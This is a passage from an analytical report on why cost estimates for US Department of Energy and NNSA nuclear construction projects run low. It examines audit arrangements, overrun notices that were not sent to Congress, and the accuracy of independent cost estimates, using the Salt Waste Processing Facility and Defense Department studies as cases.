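Overruns can also occur when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose that a project will cost $1 billion whoever builds it and that three teams estimate it independently. Each estimate is right on average, but has a standard deviation of $300 million, or 30%. The client picks the lowest. For three independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average 0.846 standard deviations below the mean, so the client's figure will average

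1,000 − 0.846 × 300 ≈ $746 million.

The project then costs $1 billion, about 34% more than the winning estimate, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. Economists call this the winner's curse. The effect grows with the number of estimates and with their error. The lowest estimate averages about $831 million with two teams and about $651 million with five. With three teams and an error of only 10%, it averages about $915 million.

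The same thing happens when officials choose between projects instead of bidders. If a department can afford ten of thirty proposals and favours those that look like good value, it will tend to pick some that are and some whose costs it has underestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. A client can correct for it by adding the expected shortfall back to the estimates, but needs a record of past errors to know roughly how large that shortfall is.

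Selection probably explains only part of the department's record. A site contractor doesn't normally compete for each project at its site, so there is often no lowest bid to choose. Selection can still occur when officials compare designs at CD-1, when offices compete for a limited budget and when the site contractor hires subcontractors. But selection is a weak explanation for the Uranium Processing Facility, which NNSA has kept through every cost increase because it has no other long-term replacement for Building 9212.

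### Causes outside the contractor's control

In 1996 GAO listed changing missions, year-by-year funding, poor incentives, and a shortage of skilled federal staff as causes. Contractors could not control the first two. GAO also noted that many projects were the first of their kind.

Changes in the department's missions explain its cancelled projects better than they explain its low estimates. Those missions changed greatly between the energy crisis of the 1970s and the end of the Cold War, and the department wasted money on projects it later dropped. In South Carolina, for example, it abandoned a plant to make material for reactor fuel when the plant was 90% complete, because the reactors had shut down. In the early 1980s it dropped five coal demonstration plants, after spending $459 million, because a new administration did not think such projects were the government's job. A change of mission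 raises the cost of a surviving project only if the project has to do more, as when Congress added sites to the clean-up of the early atomic programme.

Late funding has a clearer effect on cost, since a site still has to pay for management, security and heating while construction waits. The accelerator in Virginia was due to receive $155 million for construction in its first three years but got $94 million. Department officials said this was the main reason construction took three years longer and cost $77 million more, about a third of the original $236 million. An accelerator project in Illinois and a security project in Texas received only 40% and 43% of their planned funding over the same stage, and both went over their estimates. The officials who gave GAO this explanation had an obvious interest in blaming Congress, but delays do add these costs.

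Annual funding also creates an incentive to estimate low. GAO pointed out that it is easier to ask Congress for $100 million for one year than for the full cost of a project, which may be over $1 billion. Congress may therefore let some projects start that it would have rejected at their full price. GAO found better results when Congress funded the federal share of a clean coal programme in advance, although environmental reviews and changes of site still caused delays and cost increases in those projects.

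New technology brings unexpected problems. Engineers at the Defense Waste Processing Facility in South Carolina, which turns radioactive waste into glass, had to deal with benzene and a build-up of explosive gases. The facility's cost rose by more than $900 million, or 62%. But even in this case, the department's own assessment also blamed managers with no experience of large, first-of-a-kind projects.

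Private companies have also underestimated the cost of new technology. Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers of the RAND Corporation studied more than forty chemical and energy plants in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). They found that cost growth was closely related to how much of the technology was new and how well the company had defined the project before estimating its cost. These companies were mostly spending their own money, so estimates can be too low even without government reimbursement.

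More recent overruns also have partly external causes. For the NNSA projects with baselines in 2025, GAO reported that officials and project documents often linked cost growth to higher prices for equipment and materials, as well as to weak management by site contractors and poor work by vendors. Estimators in 2018 could not have been expected to foresee that prices would rise across the construction industry after the pandemic.

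Some causes are foreseeable even though the contractor can't control them. A contractor can't make Congress pay on time, but after several projects have received only half of their early funding, an estimator can allow for the possibility that the next one may too. Estimators can also look up how much earlier new plants exceeded their estimates, even though they can't know which part of the next plant will fail in testing. Before 2010, NNSA's headquarters listed late funding and slow decisions as risks to the Uranium Processing Facility, but the contractor left them out of its 95% figure.

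### How could anyone tell the explanations apart?

The most useful evidence would be what people privately believed when they submitted an estimate. If the estimators privately expected costs as low as the official estimate, they were optimistic or poorly informed, but if they expected higher costs, they or their superiors withheld information. Auditors could look for earlier drafts and internal reviews, or ask staff for anonymous forecasts that have no effect on approval.

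The Uranium Processing Facility offers a rare glimpse of this kind. NNSA's experts thought $2.3 billion was too low, and the agency raised the top of its range in response, which an agency trying to hide the cost would be unlikely to do. But it kept $1.4 billion as the bottom, even though the project's own analysis had ruled that figure out, and it left the allowance out of the budget. The record is consistent with an agency that wanted protection against a future overrun without having to ask for the money, but it does not establish that anyone meant to deceive Congress.

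Congressional staff who oversee NNSA are also unsure whether motive or ability explains the low estimates. In *GAO Finds Mounting Costs, Years-Long Delays Across NNSA Nuclear Projects*, a 2026 article in the construction trade publication ENR, one staff member complained that the agency has presented $6 billion buildings as $1.2 billion ones, but also doubted that it had the expertise to work out the full scope of such large projects.

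Re-running old estimates with information that became available later would provide a second kind of evidence. An analyst could put the actual prices, funding and scope into the 2018 baseline and see how much of the $3.85 billion remained. External causes would account for the part that disappeared, and poor estimating or poor performance for the rest. Comparing the assumed productivity of workers with results at earlier projects would help to separate those two. To test for selection, the analyst would also need estimates for the designs and projects that the department rejected. If selection were the main cause, the whole set of estimates would be about right on average and only the chosen ones would be low.

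Like NNSA, the Office of Science uses site contractors, reimburses their costs, depends on annual funding and builds one-of-a-kind machines, but since the 2000s it has kept most of its projects within budget. These conditions don't make large overruns inevitable. The comparison is imperfect because NNSA's buildings must meet much stricter nuclear safety and security rules. One of the staff members who spoke to ENR said that work inside the most secure areas costs four to six times as much as work outside them. GAO noted in 2010 that the Office of Science had also sometimes met its targets by dropping components from a project.

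Some of the missing evidence should already exist. After NNSA notifies Congress that a project has passed 125% of its original baseline, it must explain the root causes, including whether an unrealistic estimate contributed. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), NNSA had sent these explanations for only two of the seven projects that needed them.

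## Why did decades of audits not correct the estimates?

Auditors had identified many of these causes long before the recent overruns. In 1982 GAO found that the department approved projects before anyone had properly defined them, assumed too little inflation, allowed too little for risk and kept poor records of how it reached its figures. GAO's *Further Improvements Needed in the Department of Energy* reports that when a project outgrew its funding, the department had also cut the scope or moved costs to another category without fully telling Congress. GAO found several of the same faults in 2010.

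The audits did not correct the estimates because many of them checked past spending rather than forecasts. For almost three decades, the contractors' own employees did most of that checking. The department could also decline to act on what auditors found, and formal warnings about rising costs often did not reach Congress.

### Past charges and future costs

The Department of Energy's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, considers the incurred-cost audit the most important check on what site contractors spend. Auditors compare a contractor's claims with its timesheets, invoices and accounts. They might find that it charged for hours nobody worked, paid an executive more than the rules allow, or billed the department for another customer's overheads.

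Auditors can also challenge costs they consider unreasonable, so they may expose some waste, but they would find nothing to report in an honest overrun like the one at the imaginary X-ray facility.

The sums that audits might recover are also small compared with the growth in project estimates. In 2021 the Inspector General hoped that better audits would recover up to $48.75 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $17.3 billion that site contracts cost in fiscal year 2019. The baseline for the Uranium Processing Facility alone rose by $3.85 billion, or about 79 years of such recoveries. Audits may save more than this by deterring improper charges.

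### Contractors' employees as auditors

The audits were often weak even as checks on spending. Since the late 1940s the government had followed a policy of "least interference" with its contractors, relying on periodic audits of their charges. The Inspector General was supposed to audit each large contractor every five years, but GAO's *Energy’s Material Financial Management Weaknesses Require Corrective Action* (1993) gives the actual interval as 10 to 12 years in April 1990 and 14 years by March 1992. The Inspector General blamed a staff shortage.

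In December 1991 the Inspector General set up a task force to find a solution, with members from the Inspector General's office, the department's finance office and the contractors. The task force recommended leaving most of the audit work to the contractors' internal auditors, since most contracts already required them to audit costs every year. The Inspector General adopted this plan, which became known as the Cooperative Audit Strategy, in May 1992 and began a trial that October. The trial grew to include 15 contractors, and the Inspector General and the Secretary of Energy approved the plan in 1994. The Inspector General also dropped the five-year target.

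GAO objected that contractors' employees would appear to have a conflict of interest and that the Inspector General had not compared the cost of alternatives, such as using federal auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency or private accounting firms. The Inspector General's office replied that none of the alternatives was practical. It thought the defence auditors unsuitable because site contractors' accounts were merged with the department's own. Some members of Congress opposed using private firms for government audits, and any outside audit would duplicate the internal audits that the government was already paying for. The office promised to test the contractors' work every year and said that a peer review system would maintain standards.

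The shortage was real, but it seems to have been more of federal posts than of money. The contractors already had 180 internal auditors, who cost $13 million a year, and the plan called for more than 100 others. GAO estimated that the total cost would rise to about $20 million, all of which the government would pay through the contracts. Congress had also just funded 50 new posts for the Inspector General, expecting the office to return to the five-year cycle. The office gave 29 of them to its audit branch, as it had said it would, but planned no increase in the roughly 53 staff who audited contractors' charges.

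Under the strategy, a contractor's auditors decided which charges to test and what to report. A federal contracting officer ruled on the charges the auditors questioned but did not examine the others. The Inspector General's staff looked at the auditors' training and files, generally without retesting the transactions. If the contractor's auditors missed an improper charge, or chose not to report it, probably nobody else would find it.

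The auditors had reasons not to look too closely. The contractor hired, supervised and paid them. At the Lawrence Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories, the chief auditors received bonuses of $35,000 to $57,000 that depended on the contractor's fee. They had held their posts for 9 to 30 years, whereas the Defense Contract Audit Agency moves its audit managers to a different contractor every five to seven years.

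Some auditors concealed problems. At the Savannah River Site, internal auditors found purchases that nobody had properly approved. Their chief let officials approve the purchases three years late and left the finding out of the final report. At Oak Ridge, auditors working for the clean-up contractor UCOR reviewed $30.7 million in charges from one subcontractor. They could find no supporting documents for $5.7 million of it but did not formally question those charges. The subcontractor's owner pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to defraud the government and admitted using false invoices to pass cash to the son of UCOR's president. In 2019 the Inspector General questioned all $30.7 million.

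The Inspector General reviewed the strategy nine times between 2017 and 2021 and concluded that the contractors' auditors had not tested charges adequately. The largest sums concerned overheads, such as management and legal services. Overheads make up about half of all charges, and contractors must divide them fairly among their projects. The Inspector General questioned $26 million at Idaho, where the chief auditor had earlier helped approve the accounting method at issue. Another contractor had collected $20.8 million too much for some overheads and $11.1 million too little for others. A questioned cost is not necessarily a loss, since money charged to the wrong account may still have paid for useful work.

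Many required audits never took place. In 2019 GAO found that over ten years contractors had failed to audit more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs, some of them so old that the six-year limit for recovering improper payments had passed. It is unknown how much of that money contractors misspent. Lawrence Livermore's auditors covered only $32 million of $252 million in subcontract charges over three years. Several contractors had also wrongly labelled subcontracts as fixed-price, which exempted those subcontracts from audit.

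Naval Reactors, the NNSA programme that supplies the navy's nuclear propulsion, stayed out of the Cooperative Audit Strategy and kept using federal auditors to examine its contractor's charges. Yet the baseline for its spent fuel facility in Idaho rose from $1.7 billion in 2018 to $4.5 billion in May 2025, the largest percentage increase among the 14 NNSA projects that GAO examined that year. If contractors' self-audits had caused the low estimates, we would expect Naval Reactors to have done better. One project is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with audits of charges having little effect on forecasts. The strategy probably let contractors keep some money they should have repaid, but it is much less likely to explain the overruns.

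### The replacement audits

In April 2021 the Inspector General compared the cooperative audit strategy to a fox guarding a henhouse and recommended abandoning it. The office now argued that federal law had always required independent auditors. GAO, by contrast, had thought in 1993 that using contractors' auditors complied with government standards but needed care. The department agreed to cooperate with the change, although its acting secretary had defended the old audits as effective and efficient, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General Likens Cooperative Audits at DOE to ‘Fox-Guarding-the-Henhouse’* (2021).

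The Inspector General estimated that independent audits would take 87 staff and cost about $18.7 million a year. By the fiscal year 2025 budget request, the estimate had risen 134%, to $43.7 million. GAO found that in the first estimate, the Inspector General's office had assumed that it would use only its own staff and that the number of site contracts would stay at 23, and had left out related work such as reviews of contractors' business systems.

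The number of contracts has since risen to 25, but in proportion that would add only $1.6 million. Using outside auditors explains more of the increase. In 2024 the accounting firm that does some of the audits charged between $110 and $185 an hour. Even if the firm did all the work planned in 2021 at its highest rate, the annual cost would be

87 staff × 2,080 hours × $185 ≈ $33.5 million.

The other $10 million or so must have come from elsewhere, such as extra work, longer audits or inflation.

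Officials in the Inspector General's office told GAO that the $18.7 million estimate was rough, based on limited data from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, and meant to start a discussion. They thought the programme was urgent, so they launched it knowing that their planning was incomplete. Sponsors of many construction projects could explain their early estimates the same way. The Inspector General's office earned no contractor's fee and knew the department's record well, yet its first estimate was less than half of the later one, so being independent of contractors evidently doesn't stop people from being optimistic about their own work.

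The low figure also made the case for the new audits look stronger. The Inspector General forecast $48.75 million in recoveries by assuming that the office would match the defence auditors, who recovered 2.6 times what they spent. At the original cost, the government would gain $30 million a year. If the audits cost $43.7 million and recoveries stayed the same, it would gain only about $5 million. A larger budget may bring in more money, but the Inspector General can't count on a proportional rise in recoveries, because much of the budget increase corrects a mistake in the first estimate.

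By December 2024, outside auditors had completed 14 audits of 11 site contracts for the Inspector General, and the office's own staff had completed none. In March 2024, the office had only 40 people for the work. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Calendar Year 2026* (2026) lists an audit of charges from fiscal years 2016 to 2018 by Consolidated Nuclear Security, the contractor building the Uranium Processing Facility. Because recoveries have a six-year limit, some of the findings may have come too late to be of use. Other listed audits cover charges as recent as 2023, and DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audits Fiscal Year 2026 Work Plan* (2025) includes audits of some 2025 charges, so the office may be catching up.

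### Advice that the department could decline

An agency's head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about a GAO recommendation, but does not have to follow it. In 1993 GAO advised the Energy Department's Inspector General to consider alternatives to the contractors' auditors. The Inspector General disagreed and planned no action, so GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". The Inspector General's office did not recommend the change itself until 2021.

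The Inspector General can't order a contractor to repay money either. Contracting officers decide whether to disallow a cost, and they may reject the auditors' advice. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), managers ruled on $260.6 million of questioned or unsupported costs between October 2025 and March 2026 and disallowed none of it. If this result is typical, contractors have little to fear from an audit. But six months is a short period, and the auditors may have been wrong about some of these costs, or contractors may have found the missing documents.

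Advice about estimates met similar resistance. In 2010 GAO recommended that the department require its contractors to follow best practices when estimating costs. ENR's *Outdated Cost Estimating Hurts DOE Project Control, Says GAO* quotes GAO's warning that without such a requirement and proper supervision, the department had "effectively ceded a significant portion of its control". The department issued a new project order that November without the requirement. GAO counted the report's other five recommendations as implemented, but it was sometimes generous. One asked for independent estimates of major projects at CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3, and GAO accepted a rule that covered only one of these points.

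Four years later, GAO's *DOE Needs to Revise Requirements and Guidance for Cost Estimating* (2014) compared the department's rules with 12 best practices. The department's order required only one of them, an independent cost estimate for larger projects. A 2011 guide covered ten of the 12 well, but it was optional and the order did not mention it. NNSA programmes, such as those extending the life of nuclear weapons, did not have to follow any of the 12. NNSA officials told GAO that they trusted their contractors, so they had less need to review budget estimates formally.

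GAO also examined 50 reviews of 21 NNSA projects, completed between February 2009 and February 2014. Reviewers had found 113 weaknesses in the cost estimates, across 39 of the reviews. GAO traced 71 of these weaknesses, or 63%, to four basic steps: breaking the work into parts, stating the assumptions, analysing the risks and documenting the estimate.

Reviewers often found the same kinds of weakness again on the same project. Four successive reviews in 2012 and 2013 criticized the assumptions behind the estimate for the Waste Solidification Building in South Carolina. The reviewers may have objected to different assumptions each time, but the earlier criticism had not solved the problem. Reviews in 2009, 2011 and 2012 found that the estimate for another South Carolina plant, meant to turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, was not properly up to date. That plant's estimated cost rose from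 $4.8 billion to $7.7 billion between 2007 and 2012. Reviewers could also miss problems. Three reviews of the Uranium Processing Facility in 2012 and 2013 recorded no weaknesses in its estimate, shortly before NNSA gave up the single-building design.

The department agreed with GAO's five recommendations in 2014, but said it would consider making the 12 practices mandatory only when it next revised its order, after November 2016. GAO complained that this might show a lack of urgency. The Secretary of Energy acted sooner, calling in a June 2015 memo for the order, the guide and the department's contracting rules to follow the practices. The department added references to the guide to its order in May 2016, and NNSA issued new rules for its programmes in February 2019. GAO then counted all five recommendations as implemented.

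The new rules did not end the overruns. All 14 projects in GAO's 2025 audit got their first baselines from NNSA in 2018 or later, well after the memo, yet seven had already grown by at least 25%. Growth might have been worse without the rules, and the pandemic and later price rises affected many of these projects. GAO counts a recommendation as implemented once the department changes its procedures, whether or not the estimates improve.

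### Notices that Congress did not receive

A 2011 law requires NNSA to notify Congress of large overruns. NNSA must report the baseline of any construction project above $65 million to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of setting it. It must also notify them within 30 days of determining that the cost will exceed the 125% limit. Within 90 days of that notice, it must say whether the project will continue and explain the root causes of the overrun. If the project continues, NNSA must also certify that it is still necessary, that no alternative would meet the need, and that its managers can control the cost.

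The law resembles one for military weapons programmes but is weaker. A weapons programme with a critical overrun is presumed to end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue, whereas an NNSA project continues by default.

NNSA reported the baselines of all 14 projects but sent only two of the seven notices of cost growth it owed, both late. The cost of an eighth project had grown by 49%, but NNSA did not plan to send a notice because the original baseline had been below $65 million.

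The omissions at the Uranium Processing Facility were especially large. NNSA notified Congress that the cost of the support buildings had risen by $54 million. It sent no notice for the main process building or the salvage building, whose combined cost had risen by $3.8 billion. In November 2022, department documents showed that two of the facility's three unfinished parts would exceed their baselines by more than 25% and the third by nearly as much. By June 2025, six months after the department had approved new baselines for the two large buildings, the committees had still received no formal notice about either.

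NNSA officials pointed out that they also kept the committees informed through monthly reports, emails and quarterly briefings, so Congress probably knew about the large overruns in general terms. But in these updates NNSA did not have to certify that a project was still necessary or explain why the estimate had failed. The explanations it did send were poor. The one for the support buildings, for example, did not address whether unrealistic expectations or immature technology had contributed to the overrun.

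Officials said they had waited to send the notice until each project had a new baseline, which can take months or years. They also argued that 90 days is too short to set a new baseline and investigate the causes properly. That is a reasonable argument for extending the analysis deadline, but it doesn't justify withholding the initial warning, which only has to state that costs will pass the limit.

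The law may also discourage honest reporting. NNSA officials mentioned two provisions that could reduce the bonuses of federal officials and the awards of contractors who send a notice of cost growth. If the penalty depends on the notice, people can avoid it by not reporting the overrun. NNSA officials had not told Congress about this possible effect. GAO did not establish that this was why notices were missing, and NNSA's cost-estimating office mainly blamed poor management of the process. The office had new templates in use by September 2025, and NNSA promised to finish its reporting procedures and root-cause guidance by the end of September 2026.

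## What is an independent cost estimate, and is it more accurate?

An independent cost estimate gives officials a second forecast of a project's cost before they commit the money, whereas audits and overrun notices come afterward. According to GAO, independent estimates are usually higher and more accurate than the project team's own. The few existing studies mostly support this, but some independent estimates have also been much too low.

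### How a second team estimates the same project

For the imaginary X-ray facility, the laboratory first gives the independent team its drawings, equipment list, schedule and performance requirements, so that both teams price the same project.

The independent team then chooses a method. The simplest is analogy, which starts from the actual cost of a similar project. If an earlier X-ray facility cost $600 million, the new one is 20% larger and prices have risen by 10%, the estimate is

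600 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ $790 million.

This assumes that cost rises in proportion to size and that the earlier facility was typical. With data on many past projects, estimators can instead fit a formula that relates cost to a few measurable features. OSD CAIG (2001), the Defense Department's cost office at the time, gave the example of a formula for the cost of a part that steers a missile's radar beam. The formula was fitted to data from earlier missiles, such as the Patriot, and related the part's cost to the antenna's diameter, the number of receiving channels and the number of axes on which the antenna turns.

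Contractors more often use an item-by-item build-up, in which they price every magnet, pump and hour of labour and add up the prices. A build-up shows where the money will go, but it requires a mature design and covers only the items that somebody has thought to list. The actual cost of a finished project includes late deliveries, repeated work and whatever else its planners forgot. A second team that estimates by analogy or formula may therefore catch omissions that a second build-up would repeat.

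Whichever method the independent team uses, it should not start from the laboratory's figure of $680 million, because people who start with a number and look for corrections tend to end up close to it.

Once the independent team has a total of $790 million, the two sides have to explain the $110 million gap. Suppose they trace $50 million to labour hours, $40 million to longer testing and $20 million to a crane that the laboratory forgot. The laboratory adds the crane, raising its estimate to $700 million. It also shows that it has already bought some of the test equipment at a good price, so the independent team lowers its estimate to $775 million. The remaining $75 million difference is over labour and testing, and the Under Secretary can question both teams about it.

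The Under Secretary should then see both totals and a short explanation of why they differ, because the totals alone give little basis for choosing between them. The Under Secretary might choose the higher figure, add contingency to the lower one, or have the laboratory do more design work.

### When reviewers found the estimates valid

An independent cost review is cheaper than an independent cost estimate but can miss more. Reviewers may establish that the price of each magnet is fair without asking whether workers will have to install some magnets twice, so an estimate can pass review even if it leaves out a large cost.

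By 2010 the department had relied mainly on such reviews for its major projects, and GAO doubted they were useful. Of ten major clean-up projects GAO examined in 2008, four had cost estimates that rose significantly after reviewers had found the original estimates valid.

This is a poor record, but GAO had no comparison group of similar projects with independent estimates. Some of the increases may have come from later changes that no estimator could have predicted. A fairer test would give the same project both a review and an independent estimate at about the same time, which the department did at least once by accident.

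### The Salt Waste Processing Facility

The Salt Waste Processing Facility in South Carolina treats liquid waste from decades of nuclear weapons production. It separates out the most radioactive material, a small part of the waste, so that another plant can turn it into glass. In 2002 the department chose the engineering company Parsons to design and build the facility and run it for a year.

Before construction began, the Deputy Secretary of Energy asked the department's new Office of Cost Analysis for an independent estimate. The office extrapolated from the cost of a smaller plant already operating nearby and concluded that the new one could cost as much as $2.7 billion, more than twice the project team's figure. Most of the difference was money for risks that the office thought the project team had not properly covered.

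The two teams never formally reconciled their estimates. The independent team gave the project team a summary of its findings but not the supporting details. The project team added $100 million, which it considered enough to cover the risks, raising its estimate to $1.3 billion and closing about a tenth of the gap.

Within weeks of the independent estimate, the department's Office of Engineering and Construction Management also reviewed the project's costs. The two offices had not coordinated, so the project team had to brief both and give them many of the same documents. The reviewers considered the independent team's conclusions but still validated $1.3 billion. The acting Deputy Secretary approved that amount in January 2009.

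Pamela Marks, the federal official in charge of the project, gives its official cost history in *Salt Waste Processing Facility* (2021), including a final cost of $2.269 billion. The Department of Energy's *Completed Projects* (2023) confirms the figure, rounded down to $2.26 billion.

| Date | Cost | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | $600 million–2.6 billion | Range at CD-0 |
| August 2004 | $375–440 million | Range at CD-1 |
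| September 2007 | $900 million | First baseline |
| Before January 2009 | Up to $2.7 billion | Independent estimate |
| January 2009 | $1.339 billion | Second baseline |
| Early 2012 | $1.78 billion | Parsons's revised estimate |
| August 2014 | $2.322 billion | Third baseline |
| August 2020 | $2.269 billion | Final cost |

Measured against the final cost, the errors were:

project team = (1.339 − 2.269) ÷ 2.269 ≈ −41%

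independent team = (2.7 − 2.269) ÷ 2.269 ≈ +19%.

However, the independent team had included $360 million for the first radioactive operations, which the department paid for through a separate project. The final cost excludes those operations because the department declared the project complete when it authorised them to begin, as Waste Today reported. Without that $360 million, the independent estimate was about $2.34 billion, only 3% above the final cost.

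### Was the independent team right for the right reasons?

The independent estimate's error was probably larger than 3%. GAO wrote in one place that the cost "could reach" $2.7 billion and in another called this the estimate. If it was the top of a range, the independent team's central forecast was lower. The project team's figure, by contrast, was meant to be the full budget, and the plant overran it by 69%.

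The known causes of the overrun also look like bad luck. Leone (2016), in *Construction Complete, but Hard Work Just Starting on SWPF*, attributed the delay to a lack of funding from Congress, design changes the department wanted, and a subcontractor that failed to deliver ten large mixing vessels on time. Parsons dismissed the subcontractor and bought the vessels elsewhere. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Finalizes New SWPF $2.3 Billion Baseline* (2014) blamed the increase largely on late delivery of key components.

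The independent team started from the cost of a finished plant, so its estimate allowed for some trouble of this kind, even though the team probably didn't predict that a particular supplier would fail. The project team would have had to imagine each problem and estimate its cost.

Extrapolating from one plant is risky, though. The smaller plant was probably the nearby pilot facility, which according to Leone could process about one million gallons of waste a year, while the new plant was supposed to process nine million. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of about 0.6, because a tank that holds twice as much doesn't need twice as much steel. Nine times the capacity would then multiply the cost by 9^0.6, or about 3.7. With an exponent of 0.8, the multiplier would be 5.8, and the estimate would be more than 50% higher. Unless the independent team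 had good evidence for how it scaled the cost, it needed some luck to come so close.

The outside team, working from a similar plant before construction started, still came closer to the final cost than Parsons, the contractor, did later. ExchangeMonitor reported that in early 2012, after three years of construction, Parsons expected to build and start up the plant for $1.78 billion, which was 22% below the final cost.

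A proper reconciliation would have made it easier to tell skill from luck. If the independent team had listed its risks with an amount for each, the department could later have compared the list with the actual causes of the overrun. A large allowance for late equipment would be evidence of skill, while a large allowance for a problem that never occurred would suggest that the team's errors had cancelled out.

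Thomas Burns, who worked for Parsons, took a more favourable view of the cost. In *Salt Waste Processing Facility Project Lessons Learned*, Burns (2015) pointed out that the $2.3 billion total was still below the department's original estimate from 2001. That is true only of the top of the estimate, $2.6 billion. The bottom was $600 million, and the final cost of a project is likely to fall within a range that wide. The department had since approved a range of $375–440 million, in 2004, and baselines of $900 million and $1.339 billion. The final cost was more than five times the top of the 2004 range, though changes to the plant may explain part of the increase.

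Burns also warned contractors against unrealistically low baselines, arguing that the ongoing costs of a project waiting for more money can exceed the extra cost of a realistic baseline. If this happened at the Salt Waste Processing Facility, the low estimate added to the final cost and so widened the gap between them. The plant might then have cost less than $2.269 billion if the department had budgeted for the independent team's figure from the start.

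### Independent of whom?

The Salt Waste team worked for the Energy Department, but not for Parsons or the office that wanted the plant. Many estimates called independent come from people closer to the project. The contractor for the National Synchrotron Light Source II hired a firm to make two independent estimates of the construction work. GAO considered them useful but not fully independent, because the contractor had a stake in the project's approval. The estimates also left out part of the project.

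Reviewers can be independent of the project team but still work for the same agency. For a plant to make plutonium pits at Los Alamos, the project team estimated $2.7–3.9 billion. NNSA employees from outside the team estimated $2.93–3.55 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021). The midpoints are almost identical, at $3.3 billion and $3.24 billion. This could mean that the project team had estimated well, or that both groups shared NNSA's assumptions. NNSA declined to release the review, so outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

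The word "independent" has an even narrower meaning in small construction jobs. Site contractors often hire builders for these jobs at a fixed price, and they get an independent estimate to judge whether a bid is reasonable before accepting it. In September 2025 GAO compared the estimates with the final costs of 252 such subcontracts at NNSA sites, all completed in fiscal year 2023. Final costs exceeded the estimates by $37.5 million in total, or about 14%. Costs were higher than the estimate on 161 of the subcontracts and more than double the estimate on 19.

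The estimators were independent of the team buying the work, but they still worked for the site contractor, either in a separate team or at an outside firm. GAO had no second set of estimates from people who didn't work for the contractor, so its study can't show whether greater independence would have reduced the bias.

The timing of the cost growth also matters. All but $1.9 million of the $37.5 million came after the site contractors had awarded the subcontracts. The original estimates came to roughly $270 million, so in total they differed from the agreed prices by less than 1%. The estimators had predicted well what builders would charge for the work as described. (Some of this agreement comes from the procedure. If the bids are far from the estimate, the contractor may ask for a new estimate and start again.)

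Most of the growth therefore came from changes to the work or from surprises during construction. In one case, the contractor asked a builder already on site to install extra utilities, which avoided a separate purchase. This and other expenses raised the price from $3.2 million to $5.5 million. The increase was hardly an estimating error, since the government got more work for the extra money.

In another case, workers were adding a power supply to an old building. A nuclear facility on the site needed constant power, so the designers couldn't switch off the electricity to inspect the wiring and relied on old drawings instead. The drawings didn't match the building, and the builder had bought a transformer that wouldn't work there. The price rose from just under $5.5 million to more than $7 million. An estimator from another department would have used the same drawings and probably made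 the same mistake, unless the estimate included an allowance for surprises in old buildings.

### Evidence from the Defense Department

The Defense Department has used independent estimates since 1972, and its record offers the best evidence on their accuracy. By law, whoever estimates the cost of a major weapons programme must be outside the control of the military service buying the weapon, but may work for the Defense Department.

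McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005), in *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, said they knew of no earlier study that had directly tested the accuracy of independent estimates. They started with 63 weapons that had entered full development between 1985 and 1998, but could find the necessary records for only 25. For each weapon, they compared the independent estimate and the service's own estimate with the actual cost of buying it. They adjusted the costs for inflation, the number bought and, as far as possible, later improvements. They counted an estimate as acceptable if it was within about 25% of the adjusted cost.

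For 17 of the weapons, the two estimates were within about 10% of each other, and the researchers gave both the same rating. For the other eight, the independent estimate was more than 10% higher, which was normally enough for officials to question the service's figure.

| Estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, where they roughly agreed (17 weapons) | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Military service, where they disagreed (8) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
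| Independent, where they disagreed (8) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Military service, all 25 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| Independent, all 25 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Overall, 72% of the independent estimates were acceptable, compared with 60% of the services' estimates. The difference is modest, but an official who knew nothing else about a programme could have learned a lot from the size of the gap between its two estimates. When the independent estimate was much higher, the service's estimate turned out to be too low in six cases out of eight. When the two roughly agreed, the service's was too low in only two out of 17.

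The independent estimates raised two false alarms in the eight disputed cases and missed two of the eight service estimates that were too low. If they had simply been higher everywhere, they would have caught more of the low estimates but raised many more false alarms.

These numbers are so small that one or two different results would change the percentages considerably. The missing records may also have belonged to unusual programmes. Four of the eight disputed programmes had complicated histories, such as a cancellation during development or a new kind of contract, which makes their ratings less reliable. McNicol and his colleagues called their results indicative rather than definitive.

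They also tested a common objection to independent estimates. Critics within the services argued that a higher estimate is self-fulfilling because managers who receive more money lose a means of controlling the contractor and will find ways to spend the extra. The programme would then stay within its budget but cost more than it needed to.

The researchers reasoned that if a programme had too much money, its managers would add features without asking for more funds, or officials would be able to cut its budget without cutting the work. Only one of the 25 programmes had received its full procurement budget on the basis of the independent estimate. It showed neither sign of excess and still overran that estimate by 20–25%. One case can't settle the question, especially because waste can also take the form of slow or careless work. The Salt Waste Processing Facility doesn't help settle it either,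 because the department approved the lower figure.

### Did costs grow less after independent estimates began?

McNicol and his colleagues looked at whether weapons programmes kept closer to their budgets after the Defense Department introduced independent estimates. They reported that average growth in procurement costs fell from 30% for programmes approved between 1970 and 1973 to 16% for those approved in the following decade. The share of programmes whose costs grew by more than 30% fell from 40% to 20%.

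The first group had only 15 programmes, and many other things changed in those years. The services may also have estimated more carefully because they knew that someone would review their work. That benefit would come from the scrutiny, even if the independent estimates were no more accurate than the services' own.

In 1992 the independent office gained more staff and took full responsibility for the estimates, but the share of programmes with cost growth above 30% went back up to 38% among those approved between 1993 and 1997. The researchers noted that officials enforced realistic budgeting less strictly in those years. This suggests that a stronger estimating office has little effect if decision-makers are not interested in its figures.

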